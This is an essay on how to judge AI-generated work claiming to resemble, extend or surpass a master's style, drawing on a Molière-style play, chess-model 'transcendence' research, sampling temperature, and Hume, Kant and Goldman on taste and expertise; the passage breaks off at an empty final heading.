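# Judging AI work that claims to extend or surpass a master's style

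## What it means to extend or surpass a master, and why the claim is hard to check

Generative AI models, which produce text, images or music on request, can work in the style of a particular artist. In May 2026 a theatre company from Sorbonne University in Paris performed *L'Astrologue ou les Faux Présages* (The Astrologer, or the False Omens), a comedy in the style of Molière, who died in 1673, at the royal opera house in Versailles. A language model wrote the text under close direction from scholars and three artists. According to Sorbonne Université's *Dossier de presse L'Astrologue ou les Faux Présages* (2026), the project began with the question of what Molière would have written had he lived, and its makers also wondered whether the result could resemble his work. Sorbonne University's web page about the play, *L’Astrologue ou les Faux Présages*, describes the more modest aim of plausibility.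 Reviewers went further, and one from the magazine *Télérama*, quoted in La Brèche's *L’IA générative ou l’art du théâtre sur commande* (2026), credited the show with bringing Molière back to life.

People make different claims about AI work in a master's style, and evidence for one may be worthless for another. A model's *exemplars* are the works or performances it learned from, such as Molière's comedies or the recorded games of a group of chess masters. A *resemblance claim* is the claim that people cannot tell a new work from the master's own. A *counterfactual claim* is the claim that the new work is what the master would, or could, have made. A *superiority claim* is the claim that the new work is better than the exemplars.

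### What would make each claim true

Whether a work can pass for the master's depends on who is looking, for how long and with what help. A claim of resemblance is therefore neither true nor false until the kind of judge is specified. It is then true if judges of that kind do no better than guessing. Researchers measure this with a *discrimination test*, in which they mix genuine and machine-made works, withhold the sources, and ask the judges which is which. They then compare the share of correct answers with the *chance rate*, the share expected from guessing alone. The chance rate is 50% with two possible answers, and 25% if judges must find the one genuine work among four. Small tests tend to favor the machine because they can miss a real ability to tell the works apart. If twenty judges answer one question each and thirteen get it right, they score 65%, but twenty people guessing would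 do at least that well about 13% of the time. That result rules out neither guessing nor a real ability.

The claim that a master would or could have written a work is about something that never happened, so no observation can settle it directly. People often confuse the two versions, but "would have written" picks out one work or a few, while "could have written" allows for thousands and is easily met by a competent imitation. The available evidence is biographical: drafts, letters, the books the master owned, and the direction the style was moving. Sorbonne Université uses this kind of evidence to support astrology as the subject of the Versailles play. Molière had already mocked astrology in *Les Amants magnifiques*, and a comet had revived superstition in Paris shortly before his death. These facts are decent evidence for the theme but give almost no support to any particular line. Researchers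 can get somewhat closer by hiding a real work from a model and asking it to fill the gap, though this tests the method on a work that the master did make.

A claim of superiority is unclear until it specifies in what respect the new work is better, to whom, and than which of the master's works. Those works vary in quality, so a new one may beat the average and still fall well short of the best. The usual evidence is a *blind preference test*, in which judges choose the better or the more faithful of two works without knowing who made them. Such a test shows what those judges prefer, and it bears on superiority over the master only if one of the two works is the master's own, which is often not the case. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI imitations of famous authors with imitations by trained human writers. The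 imitated author's own passage appeared only in the comparisons of style, as a reference, so a win in that study is evidence of superiority over other imitators, not over the author.

Blinding removes prejudice about the maker, but it also removes information that readers ordinarily use. Pease and Colton, in *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity*, cite a poetry reviewer who would find a certain poem about childbirth rather mediocre if a mother had written it but insightful if a man had.

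### An invented chorale

Suppose a model sets a Lutheran hymn tune in four voices, as Johann Sebastian Bach did several hundred times. No such letter exists, but suppose we also found one in which Bach, a year before his death, tells a pupil exactly how he means to harmonise this tune, with a bass that descends by semitones and an unresolved dissonance near the end. We could then check a claim about what Bach would have written, which we usually can't do.

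The model produces several settings. One uses the cadences and part-writing of Bach's earlier chorales, and organists cannot tell it from them. It is plainly not what he was planning, and nobody thinks it better than the pieces it copies, so it satisfies only the resemblance claim. Another follows the plan in the letter. Organists who have not read the letter reject it as unlike Bach, and most find it dull, yet it is the only setting with a good counterfactual claim. A third uses harmonies from a century later. Musicians prefer it to Bach's own chorales in a blind comparison, although any student could tell that he did not write it, so at most it satisfies the superiority claim.

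The chorale setting fools the organists because it contains nothing they have not already met in Bach. A noticeable new device would have given them a clue. So the better a work does in a discrimination test, the less novelty it can contain that its judges would notice. A model could still improve on Bach by degree. If all its chorales were as good as Bach's best dozen, each would pass the test individually, and only the consistent quality across them would look odd.

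Researchers on machine creativity saw this difficulty well before the current models. According to the survey *AI Methods in Algorithmic Composition* (2014), which cites the researcher Ariza, asking listeners to tell machine music from human music is a valid test for a system meant only to imitate, but it does not establish that a system is truly creative. Pease and Colton give the example of photo filters, which make pictures look remarkably Impressionist but do not innovate. They also object to a looser test from the philosopher Margaret Boden, under which an art program passes if people cannot distinguish its work from a human's, *or* if they see as much aesthetic value in it, or both. The "or" joins two properties that can occur separately, as they do in the chorales. People may recognise a work at once as a machine's and still value it highly.

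### The evaluator's problem

People can check a claim of superiority by comparing the work with the exemplars or by asking experts who learned the art from them. These checks may not be enough to distinguish a work that goes beyond both the exemplars and the experts from a failed experiment. Both kinds of work depart from the exemplars, and both may puzzle the experts, whose sense of what is good comes from those same exemplars.

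Experts can judge most strange new works correctly and still reject most of the real advances. In a hypothetical set of 1,010 such works, 10 are advances and 1,000 are failures. The experts reject 95% of the failures and, because the advances are also strange, 80% of the advances. They therefore reject 950 failures and 8 advances, and accept 50 failures and 2 advances. Their verdicts are correct in 952 of the 1,010 cases, about 94%, which would make them look reliable, but only 2 of the 52 works they accept are advances. Almost all of their correct verdicts are on failures, so an evaluator can infer little from their overall accuracy about how they would treat a rare advance.

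The 80% here is only an assumption, and how often real experts miss real advances is an empirical question. The problem has the same structure whatever the true figure is. Pease and Colton include a similar problem in their scale of stages for creative software. At the discovery stage, a program's work is different enough from known work to have an impact but similar enough for people to assess it by current standards. At the next stage, disruption, some of the work is too different for that, and people have to invent new contexts in which to judge it. At the last stage, disorientation, all of the work is too different. The scale describes the situation well, but it offers no way to tell a program at the last stage from one that is producing rubbish.

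The claim to surpass a master is easier to check in fields that have *ground truth*, a right answer that doesn't depend on the judges' opinions. Chess has it in part. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that anyone can see whether a chess program won, but once the program plays far better than people do, no human can reliably say whether one of its moves was correct. A baffling move may be brilliant or a blunder, but results over many games at least show whether the player who makes such moves is strong. Chorales have no comparable results to show whether a composer who writes baffling chords is good. Musicians can count breaches of the rules of part-writing, but those rules describe what Bach and his contemporaries did, so the count measures how closely a chorale resembles their work.

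### How a model learns a style

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far, and writes by choosing probable words one after another. There are two common ways to make such a model write like one author. *In-context prompting* means giving it instructions and sample passages without changing the model. *Fine-tuning* means training it further on a chosen body of work, which changes the numbers inside the model that determine its probabilities.

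Chakrabarty and colleagues used both prompting and fine-tuning. Their prompt contained 20 excerpts from across an author's work, a description of the author's style that literature students had helped to write, and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain. The human writers received the same material. For fine-tuning, the researchers bought the complete books of 30 living authors, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had a model summarize what happens in each one. The model under training was given a summary and the author's name and had to produce the original excerpt. Training adjusted the model to make the author's actual words more probable. After many such exercises, it could write a scene in the author's manner from a summary it had never seen. The training data excluded the passages that the human writers were imitating, so the model could not simply recall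 them.

Neither method rewards writing that is better than the author's. In fine-tuning, the model gets no credit for a better sentence than the one in the book, and any probability it gives that sentence leaves less for the author's. The result might still exceed its exemplars, for instance by reproducing an author's habits without the occasional lapses, but success at the training task is evidence only of resemblance.

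### Odds ratios and agreement between judges

Blind preference tests usually report their results as an *odds ratio*, the odds of choosing the AI text divided by the odds of choosing the human one. A value of 1 means no preference, and anything above 1 favours the AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 8.16 for one group of readers, which corresponds to a win rate of 74%. It is easy to misread as eight wins for every loss, or 89%. If readers pick the AI text 74 times in 100, the odds of picking it are 74 to 26, or about 2.85. The odds of picking the human text are 26 to 74, or about 0.35, and dividing the first figure by the second gives roughly 8.1. Because every vote for one text is also a vote against the other, the odds ratio is in effect the square of the ordinary odds.

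*Inter-rater agreement*, or kappa, measures how much judges agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed rate of agreement minus the rate expected from guessing, divided by one minus the rate expected from guessing. When judges choose between two texts and pick each kind about equally often, guessers agree half the time, so judges who agree on 79 pairs in 100 have a kappa of (0.79 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.58. Chakrabarty and colleagues found a kappa of 0.58 among readers with graduate training in writing who judged the style of prompted texts. Among general readers it was 0.10, barely above chance.

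A low kappa suggests that the judges may not be measuring the same thing, though it may also reflect differences of taste. Judges with similar training can agree because they all perceive a real quality in the text or because they all picked up the same prejudice, and a high kappa doesn't distinguish between the two.

### The same problem in testing AI

Evaluating AI is now difficult in general because models already outdo many of the people who grade them, and art is an unusually clear case. Chess programs passed their human critics long ago. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the 28 trained readers also wrote the short imitations that competed with the fine-tuned model's. None of them judged their own work, and on the whole they preferred the model's imitations to their colleagues'.

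Most of this work is still measured against expert opinion. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on realistic professional tasks, experts from the relevant occupation ranked pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Automated graders are faster and cheaper, but developers check them against expert judgments too. The procedure in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) accepts an automated judge once it matches experts' labels closely enough, with a target score above 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. Under that rule, a judge that detected a flaw the experts had missed would score lower for it.

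In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Progress is easiest to follow in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a more open-ended task, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The most likely explanation is that the designs were poor, but the staff's ratings alone could not distinguish a poor design from a good one whose use the staff failed to see. To tell them apart, someone would have to build the rejected evaluations and test whether they measured anything.

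## Theory: how a model can outperform the people it learned from

A model trained to imitate experts can, under certain conditions, perform better than every one of them, even though its training rewards it only for matching them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Transcendence*, and trained chess programs that did it. They call the effect *transcendence*. If the same thing could happen with a model of Bach, there would be a mechanism to support some claims of superiority. But a crowd of chess players meets the conditions of the proof much better than a single composer does.

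### Why plain imitation is not enough

In the formal setup, several experts respond to the same kinds of situation. In chess, a situation is a position and a response is a move. Each expert has some probability of choosing each response, and a *reward function* gives every response a number for how good it is. An expert's score, R, is the average reward that the expert earns over a set of test situations. Transcendence then means:

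R(model) > max[R(expert 1), ..., R(expert k)]

Zhang and colleagues consider the easiest case for learning, in which the model has unlimited data and can fit any pattern, and each expert is equally likely to have supplied any given example. The model then learns the exact average of the experts' probabilities. It still can't beat the best expert, because following the average is the same as picking an expert at random each time and copying that person. If three players would score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the model scores 0.6.

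### Low temperature as a vote

Users can change how a trained model chooses among its responses without training it again. The usual control is the *temperature*, T. The model raises the probability of each response to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is:

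new p(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / [sum of p(z)^(1/T) over all responses z]

At a temperature of T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. As T falls below 1, the most likely responses become more likely and the others less likely. When T is close to zero, the model almost always picks the most likely response.

Suppose six players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays a favourite mistake that no other player shares. Averaged over the six, the best move has probability 0.4 and each of the six mistakes has 0.1. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the best move rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 0.73. At T = 0.25 the exponent is 4 and the best move rises to about 0.98. The model now finds it almost every time, although each player finds it only 40% of the time.

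Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the experts, but each player in effect splits one vote among the moves according to how often they would play them. The best move wins with 2.4 votes to 0.6 for each mistake. If each player had voted only for their favourite move, the best move would have received no votes.

By the theorem, a model achieves transcendence, meaning it beats the best expert, at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it would also beat the best expert by always choosing the most probable response, which is the winner of this vote. (The proof uses a slightly different temperature formula, but both formulas converge on the most probable response as T approaches zero, which is enough for the proof.)

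People often share mistakes, and lowering a model's temperature then amplifies them. If six players all chose the same bad move 60% of the time and the best move 40% of the time, lowering the temperature to 0.25 would raise the bad move's share to about 84%. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses the same numbers for a language model that guesses an answer with probability 0.6 and plans it with probability 0.4. At low temperature, the model nearly always guesses.

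### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on human games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training data contained only the text of the moves and the result, with no board, rules or information about the players' strength. The researchers then measured each model's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three levels of strength.

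At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The model capped at 1000 beat its cap by about 500 points, and a player with that lead should score well over 90% against the lower-rated opponent. The models beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. In 100 games by the model capped at 1000, the researchers compared its low-temperature moves with the moves it would have made at T = 1 in the same positions. Lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

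The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not diverse enough. They argue that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes such errors. They did find less variety of moves in the games with the higher cap. But they could measure variety only in common positions, which leaves out most of the middle of the game, and they compared only three datasets.

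Another possible explanation is that 1500 may be about as well as a small model can play without being given the board position, since both successful models stopped near that rating. An earlier project gives this some support. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, describes nine models of human players at ratings from 1100 to 1900, all of which receive the board position. Every one plays above the level of the players it learned from. The announcement compares the weakest model to a committee of 1100-rated players whose mistakes average out, though that model still makes many human-like blunders. If players rated 1500 and even 1900 vary enough for a vote to help, a lack of diversity is a less convincing reason for the failure at 1500. The comparison is rough, since each Maia model learned from a narrow band of ratings and the announcement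 doesn't give figures for how far each one exceeded it.

### Specialists and combined knowledge

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call voting *skill denoising* and describe two other ways for a group to outdo its members, *skill selection* and *skill generalization*. To test all three, they invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and trained language models on what those experts wrote.

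When the experts' errors were independent, the vote let the model answer more than 80% of questions correctly, even though each of the 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right.

In skill selection, the experts know different things and write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer writes 90% of the text about law and gets 90% of it right, while a cryptographer writes the other 10% and gets 20% of it right. A model that copies this mixture is right 83% of the time on law. If the figures are reversed for cryptography, the model is right 83% of the time there too, while each expert averages 55% over the two subjects. The model outperforms both experts without any change of temperature because each expert supplies most of the examples in their own subject. In the simulation, accuracy was close to perfect with enough experts, even when each knew just 1% of the facts. This suggests that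 a model trained on many composers could be more versatile than any of them, which is a much weaker claim than that it writes better chorales than Bach.

Skill generalization means answering a question that no single expert could answer. If one expert knows who founded a town and another knows where that founder was born, only someone with both facts can name the birthplace of the town's founder. This was much harder for the model, which got 34% of such questions right, against 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming the most common answer of the right type. Varied phrasing in the training text raised the figure to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%, although Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into one of selection, since some expert knows each step.

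### Removing errors and inventing

Changing a model's temperature never changes which of two moves is more likely, and a move with probability zero stays at zero. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model more consistent at choosing what its experts, taken together, already favoured. The resulting game or melody can still be new as a whole, because familiar steps can occur in a new order, but it won't include any step that the experts avoided.

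Zhang and colleagues write that their results give no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise. Abreu and colleagues likewise say that their three routes do not include *skill discovery*. Generalization comes closest, but even there the right answer followed from facts the experts had supplied.

Training a model on results instead of examples can take it beyond imitation, but the gains may be mostly corrections of near misses. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) started with a strong chess network that had learned to imitate a slower program. They trained it further by having it play against itself, with a reward for winning or drawing. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network had failed, the right move was already its second choice. The newly solved puzzles were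 ones where the original network had ranked the solution second or third, and there were no gains where it had given the solution a probability below about 5%.

This happens partly because a program that learns by trial can only be rewarded for moves it tries, and partly because the training was short and designed to keep the network close to its original preferences. AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely by playing itself, shows that self-play can go much further. But the experiment is evidence that a model can improve on the people it learned from, and even train on a reward, without finding anything they had not nearly found already.

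### One master instead of many players

The theory covers a single expert, provided the expert's mistakes are uniformly random. Suppose a master picks the best of ten options 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all ten. The best option then has probability 0.73 and each of the others has 0.03. A model that learned these probabilities exactly would choose the best option more than 98% of the time at a sampling temperature of 0.5.

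Psychologists had found a similar effect decades earlier. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients from their personality test scores. For each psychologist, he fitted a simple formula that predicted that person's ratings from the same scores. The formulas matched the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the people did, with an average correlation of 0.31 against 0.28. A formula isn't affected by fatigue, but it also leaves out any sound judgment too subtle for it to express. Goldberg's figures imply that the gain would have been about 0.07 if everything the formulas left out had been noise. Some of it was good judgment, and losing it reduced the gain by nearly 0.05.

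Real mistakes are also far from uniformly random. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a separate model on each of 400 ordinary players, then used the models to identify who had played a given set of 100 games. They were right 98.3% of the time, and 98.9% of the time when they used only the blunders. Random blunders would not reveal who made them, so these players' errors must be largely habits. Style also extends beyond memorised openings. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) reports identifying one player among 2,844 from 100 games, without the opening moves, 86% of the time.

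A single person's answers may not vary enough for averaging to help. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, asked people to estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. Averaging several answers from one untrained person improved accuracy. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, people gave nearly the same answer each time. Averaging their own answers no longer helped, but averaging across people still did. An artist with settled habits would present the same problem, although 12 rounds of estimating asterisks is very different from mastering counterpoint.

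The proof also assumes a perfect learner, and real models can fall well short of that. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a chess model, finishing with games by players rated 2200 or above. Before it was fine-tuned on individual top players' games, the model reached a rating of about 1890 against a weakened Stockfish, even though it always played its most probable move. The two ratings come from different scales, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but nothing suggests that a low temperature lifted the model above the players it had learned from.

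In art there is the further difficulty that a master's departures from the norm may be the reason people value the work. Suppose that at a certain kind of cadence a composer writes the conventional close 40% of the time, a clashing chord of his own 30% of the time, and each of three slips 10% of the time. The temperature formula gives these results:

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
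| Conventional close | 40% | 57% | 75% | 95% |
| The composer's own chord | 30% | 32% | 24% | 5% |
| The three slips together | 30% | 11% | 1% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature moderately, to T = 0.5, removes most of the slips and leaves the chord as common as before. Below that, the chord becomes rarer too, and the model writes increasingly conventional music. If the composer had used the chord 40% of the time and the conventional close 30%, the two rows would swap, and at T = 0.1 the chord would appear at 95% of these cadences, which would sound like parody. A brilliant device that he used only 10% of the time would vanish at the same rate as a slip, because the formula depends only on frequency.

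Some of these departures can survive because the context makes them likely. If the composer saved his chord for words about death, a good model would give it a high probability there, and a low temperature would preserve it. The choices that get lost are those that nothing earlier in the piece makes likely, and they probably include a master's boldest inventions.

A low temperature doesn't produce the master's most typical whole work either. Karan and Du show that sharpening each step separately is different from sharpening complete sequences. Suppose a melody opens with phrase A 40% of the time, always followed by the same answer, and with phrase B 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely answers. The most probable complete melody is the one that begins with A, at 40%, compared with 20% for each of the three that begin with B. Yet at T = 0.5, a model choosing phrase by phrase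 begins with B about 69% of the time, because it sharpens the probabilities for the next phrase without taking into account how the melody will end.

### What is missing without a score

The temperature formula works the same way on chess moves and chords, but the definition of transcendence also requires a reward function, and music has nothing comparable to the result of a chess game. Without a reward function, we can't say which of the composer's departures are mistakes, or which column of the table contains the best music.

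The reward could be readers' or listeners' preferences, such as those of the readers who preferred fine-tuned prose to human imitations. Any transcendence would then be relative to those judges. The choice of standard can affect how much a model appears to improve on people. Kaufmann and Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016) combined 35 studies that compared human judges with formulas fitted to their judgments. The formulas did better overall, and their advantage was greater when the standard was an objective outcome than when it was someone's opinion, possibly because the person setting the standard shares some of the judges' quirks and so gives a formula less credit for removing them.

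An overall score also shows when improving one skill has made a model worse overall. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of their chess network on puzzles alone. It improved more at solving puzzles than any other version in the study, but lost about 260 rating points in actual play. The researchers could detect this loss because they could have the network play matches. A model of Bach trained to make fewer part-writing errors might also get worse overall, and its makers would have no equivalent test to detect it.

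## Philosophical arguments: whether a less able judge can recognise better work

Where listeners' opinions have to take the place of a chess result, a sceptic can argue that they fail just when a model becomes better than its judges:

1. To judge a work, a person needs the abilities that it takes to make it.
2. Making the new work took abilities beyond the judge's.
3. Therefore the judge cannot tell the new work from a failure.

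### Judging and making

Judging a work does not always require the ability to make it. People who can't cook can tell a good dinner from a bad one, and mathematicians can often check a proof they could not have found. Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), mentions the anatomist Petrus Camper, who described exactly how to make the best shoe but, Kant supposed, couldn't have made one. Kant holds that judging beautiful things requires taste, while making them requires genius. Where one ability depends on the other, it is mostly making that depends on judging, because artists have to judge their own drafts. Vidmar Jovanović, in *A New Look at Kant's Genius*, argues that genius, as Kant conceives it, includes a highly developed taste.

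The sceptic can instead adopt a more plausible premise, that a judge must be able to perceive what makes the work good. Someone who hears only the top line of a fugue can't distinguish a fugue with four good melodies from one with a good melody and three lines of filler. But the argument then applies only to works with new kinds of merit that their judges can't perceive, and not every work is like that. For example, musicians could recognise the achievement of a model that always matched Bach's best dozen chorales, since they already know what is good about those twelve.

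Judges also cannot treat their own confusion as proof that a work is beyond them. Kant describes an impostor who surrounds himself with obscurity and a public that, failing to understand him, imagines it is being overwhelmed by new truths.

Judges who can't perceive a work's merits may still be able to recognise that it is better if they have evidence beyond their own impressions. For example, a colour-blind person can test whether a friend sees a difference between two jerseys by repeatedly shuffling them out of the friend's sight and asking which is which.

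### Hume's wine story

David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), takes a similar case from *Don Quixote*. Sancho Panza boasts that good judgment in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once tasted wine from a cask that was supposed to be excellent. One called it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other called it good apart from a taste of iron. Everyone laughed at them, but when the cask was empty, there was an old key at the bottom with a leather thong tied to it.

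The doubters still can't taste leather or iron, but the key gives them visible evidence that the kinsmen could. Hume points out that the kinsmen's taste would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, only harder to prove. A single success might be luck, but the test can be repeated. A taster who guessed which one of four casks was tainted would be right five times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

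In art, Hume's equivalent of the key is a general principle of composition. To convince a bad critic, we illustrate the principle with examples that he admits affect him. We then show him that the same principle applies to the piece that didn't move him. Suppose a listener enjoys hearing a tune return in the bass when an organist plays it loudly, but doesn't notice the same device in a dense chorale. Once he finds it in the score, he has to admit that the fault was in his hearing.

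However, the key confirms only that the cask contained iron and leather, and each kinsman had noticed only one of the two. It is no evidence that the wine was otherwise good, as both kinsmen said, or that a trace of leather makes wine worse. Similarly, a score can prove that a critic heard a hidden tune, but not that the tune improves the piece.

Hume draws his principles from established models and from what has pleased people before, so they are least useful for judging a work whose merits are new. He does allow them to be revised. If people enjoy something considered a fault under the rules, he holds that it is not a fault and the rule is wrong, but this leaves open whose enjoyment counts.

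### True judges and the charge of circularity

For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of "true judges", who have five qualities. An outsider could check most of these without sharing the judge's taste:

| Quality | What happens without it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | The critic notices only the most obvious features | See whether the critic detects features that the score confirms |
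| Practice | The critic is confused and hesitant | Find out how much work of this kind the critic has studied |
| Comparison | The critic admires trivial beauties | Find out how wide a range of work the critic knows |
| Freedom from prejudice | Feelings about the author distort the verdict | Hide the author's identity |
| Good sense | The critic misses beauties of design and reasoning | Ask the critic to explain how the parts serve the whole |

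The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes a common objection that this account is circular. The best works are those that true judges endorse, but we seem to identify true judges by their endorsement of the best works. The five qualities offer a way out because we can look for them in a critic without first deciding which works are best. Peter Kivy and others reply that this only replaces the circle with a regress. Someone has to decide whether a critic's taste is delicate enough, or whether the critic has made the right comparisons, and these look like new questions of taste.

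Hume answers that whether a person has these qualities is a question of fact, which people can argue over with evidence. He seems to be right about delicacy, practice and prejudice, as the checks in the table suggest. Comparison is more difficult because, while it is easy to establish that a critic knows many works, whether those are the right works depends partly on which works are good.

Some other interpreters identify Hume's standard with the general rules of art, and others with the agreement of qualified judges over many generations and cultures. On another reading, the true judges are ideal figures with no human failings. This stops the regress in principle, but nobody can consult an ideal judge about a new chorale.

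Hume's account of comparison raises a further problem for claims of superiority. He observes that people naturally suppose the most finished work they know to be the height of perfection, which is why someone who knows only common ballads will overrate them. If a model wrote something better than all existing music, every critic would at first be in the same position, having known only lesser work.

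### Kant on original nonsense

Kant defines genius as a talent for producing things for which there is no definite rule, which makes originality its main property. He adds that there can also be "original nonsense", so works of genius must be *exemplary*, meaning that they serve other people as models and as a standard for judging. A program that strings chords together at random makes original music, but other composers can't use that music as a model.

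Critics can assess a work's originality immediately by comparing it with earlier works. They need longer to tell whether it is exemplary, because it follows no rule they already know. According to Kant, others have to gather the rule from the work itself and use it to test their own talent. He calls this *following* a model, as opposed to imitating it. *Genius and Imitation* (2025) examines a contradiction in his account, since originality is impossible without some imitation, yet an original work is not supposed to be imitative. An attempt to extend a master's style faces the same difficulty, because it has to stay close enough to continue the style while adding something a copy would lack.

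If an exemplary work is one that other artists can build on, what they later do with it is evidence of its quality. That evidence can take generations to arrive. Bach died in 1750, and Felix Mendelssohn's 1829 performance of the *St Matthew Passion* did much to revive his public reputation. Composers had studied his keyboard works in the meantime, so a test based on artists would have given a result sooner than one based on the public. Hume also trusts the test of time. His example is Homer, who had pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and still pleased Paris and London in Hume's day.

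Influence is slow to appear and is unreliable evidence of quality. Bad ideas can become fashionable, and good music has no influence if nobody plays it. A model can also write far more chorales than composers could study, so a lack of influence would be weak evidence against any one chorale. A quicker version of the test might be to give a new piece to several working composers for a few months and see whether they can use its devices in good pieces of their own. Someone would still have to judge the composers' pieces, but those might be conventional enough for ordinary musicians to assess.

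Kant wants taste to discipline genius, and if a work must sacrifice one of them, he would give up some of the genius. People with taste can therefore reject some nonsense without waiting for later generations to judge it. But the same discipline may also count against real advances.

Kant also thought that art has a limit, and that it had probably reached that limit long before. If so, no model could surpass the greatest masters. He published this view when Beethoven was 19 and had not yet written his major works, which is a reason to be wary of it.

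### Choosing between experts

People who can't judge a work themselves may still be able to work out whom to believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can be justified in trusting one of two experts who disagree. The problem goes back at least to Plato, who wondered whether a person could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman is mainly concerned with experts who claim knowledge, rather than skilled performers such as violinists. A critic who says that a piece is an advance is claiming knowledge, at least if there is a fact of the matter.

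Suppose a model writes a chorale full of progressions that neither Bach nor anyone since has used. One scholar calls it an advance on Bach, and another calls it gibberish. A choir director who can't follow the harmony has to decide between them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have for trusting one expert over another.

**The experts' arguments.** Novices usually can't assess an expert's premises, or how well they support the conclusion. They can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, which is some sign of greater expertise. Goldman warns that a quick and polished speaker may merely be good at debating. In the chorale case, the director can check some premises. If the admirer says the bass plays the hymn tune backwards, the director can compare the notes. It is much harder to check whether this makes the music better.

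**Agreement from other experts.** A guru's opinion gains no support from a thousand followers who would agree with it whatever it was. Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. If two experts both accept a work as an advance, the rule says:

odds after = odds before × [P(first accepts if advance) / P(first accepts if failure)] × [P(second also accepts if advance) / P(second also accepts if failure)]

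The second expert's probabilities apply when the first has already accepted the work. If the second is just as likely to agree with a wrong verdict as with a right one, the last fraction is 1 and that agreement adds no evidence.

In the earlier hypothetical set of 10 advances and 1,000 failures, experts accept 20% of the advances and 5% of the failures. One acceptance therefore raises the odds that a work is an advance from 1 to 100 to 4 to 100, or about a 4% chance. A second, independent acceptance would raise the chance to about 14%, and it would take four independent acceptances to make an advance more likely than not. If the other experts just followed the first, the chance would stay at 4%. Agreement among musicians who trained on the same exemplars is probably stronger evidence than copied verdicts but weaker than independent ones, because these musicians can share mistakes without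 copying each other.

Goldman treats a qualification as another form of agreement, since the people who award it approve of the candidate's methods and knowledge. A doctorate in Bach's harmony is good evidence that a scholar knows the exemplars, but weaker evidence that the scholar can recognise valuable departures from them.

**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a finding that 38% of published studies on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions when nonprofits sponsored them, against 5% when drug companies did. The choir director should ask whether the admirer has a stake in the company that made the model, or whether the critic sells chorales. A bias that a whole profession shares is harder to detect. If most musicians resent machines, their agreement could reflect that resentment, though hiding the source of the music would reduce this effect.

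Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence available to a novice. Most people today can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether one happens. Some predictions about art can be checked in the same way. A scholar may attribute an anonymous piece to Bach before someone finds the signed manuscript. A director may say that a comedy will get more laughs without a certain scene, and anyone can then count the laughs.

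A scholar's past opinions of controversial music are less useful, because they can be compared only with later opinion, which the scholar may have helped to form. The director would do best to favour the scholar with the better record of perceiving things that others could later confirm. The director must still infer that a scholar who perceives well also judges value well. Goldman describes his conclusion as decidedly mixed, and the case for trusting experts about art is weaker than the case for trusting them about eclipses.

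### Whether the maker's nature settles the question

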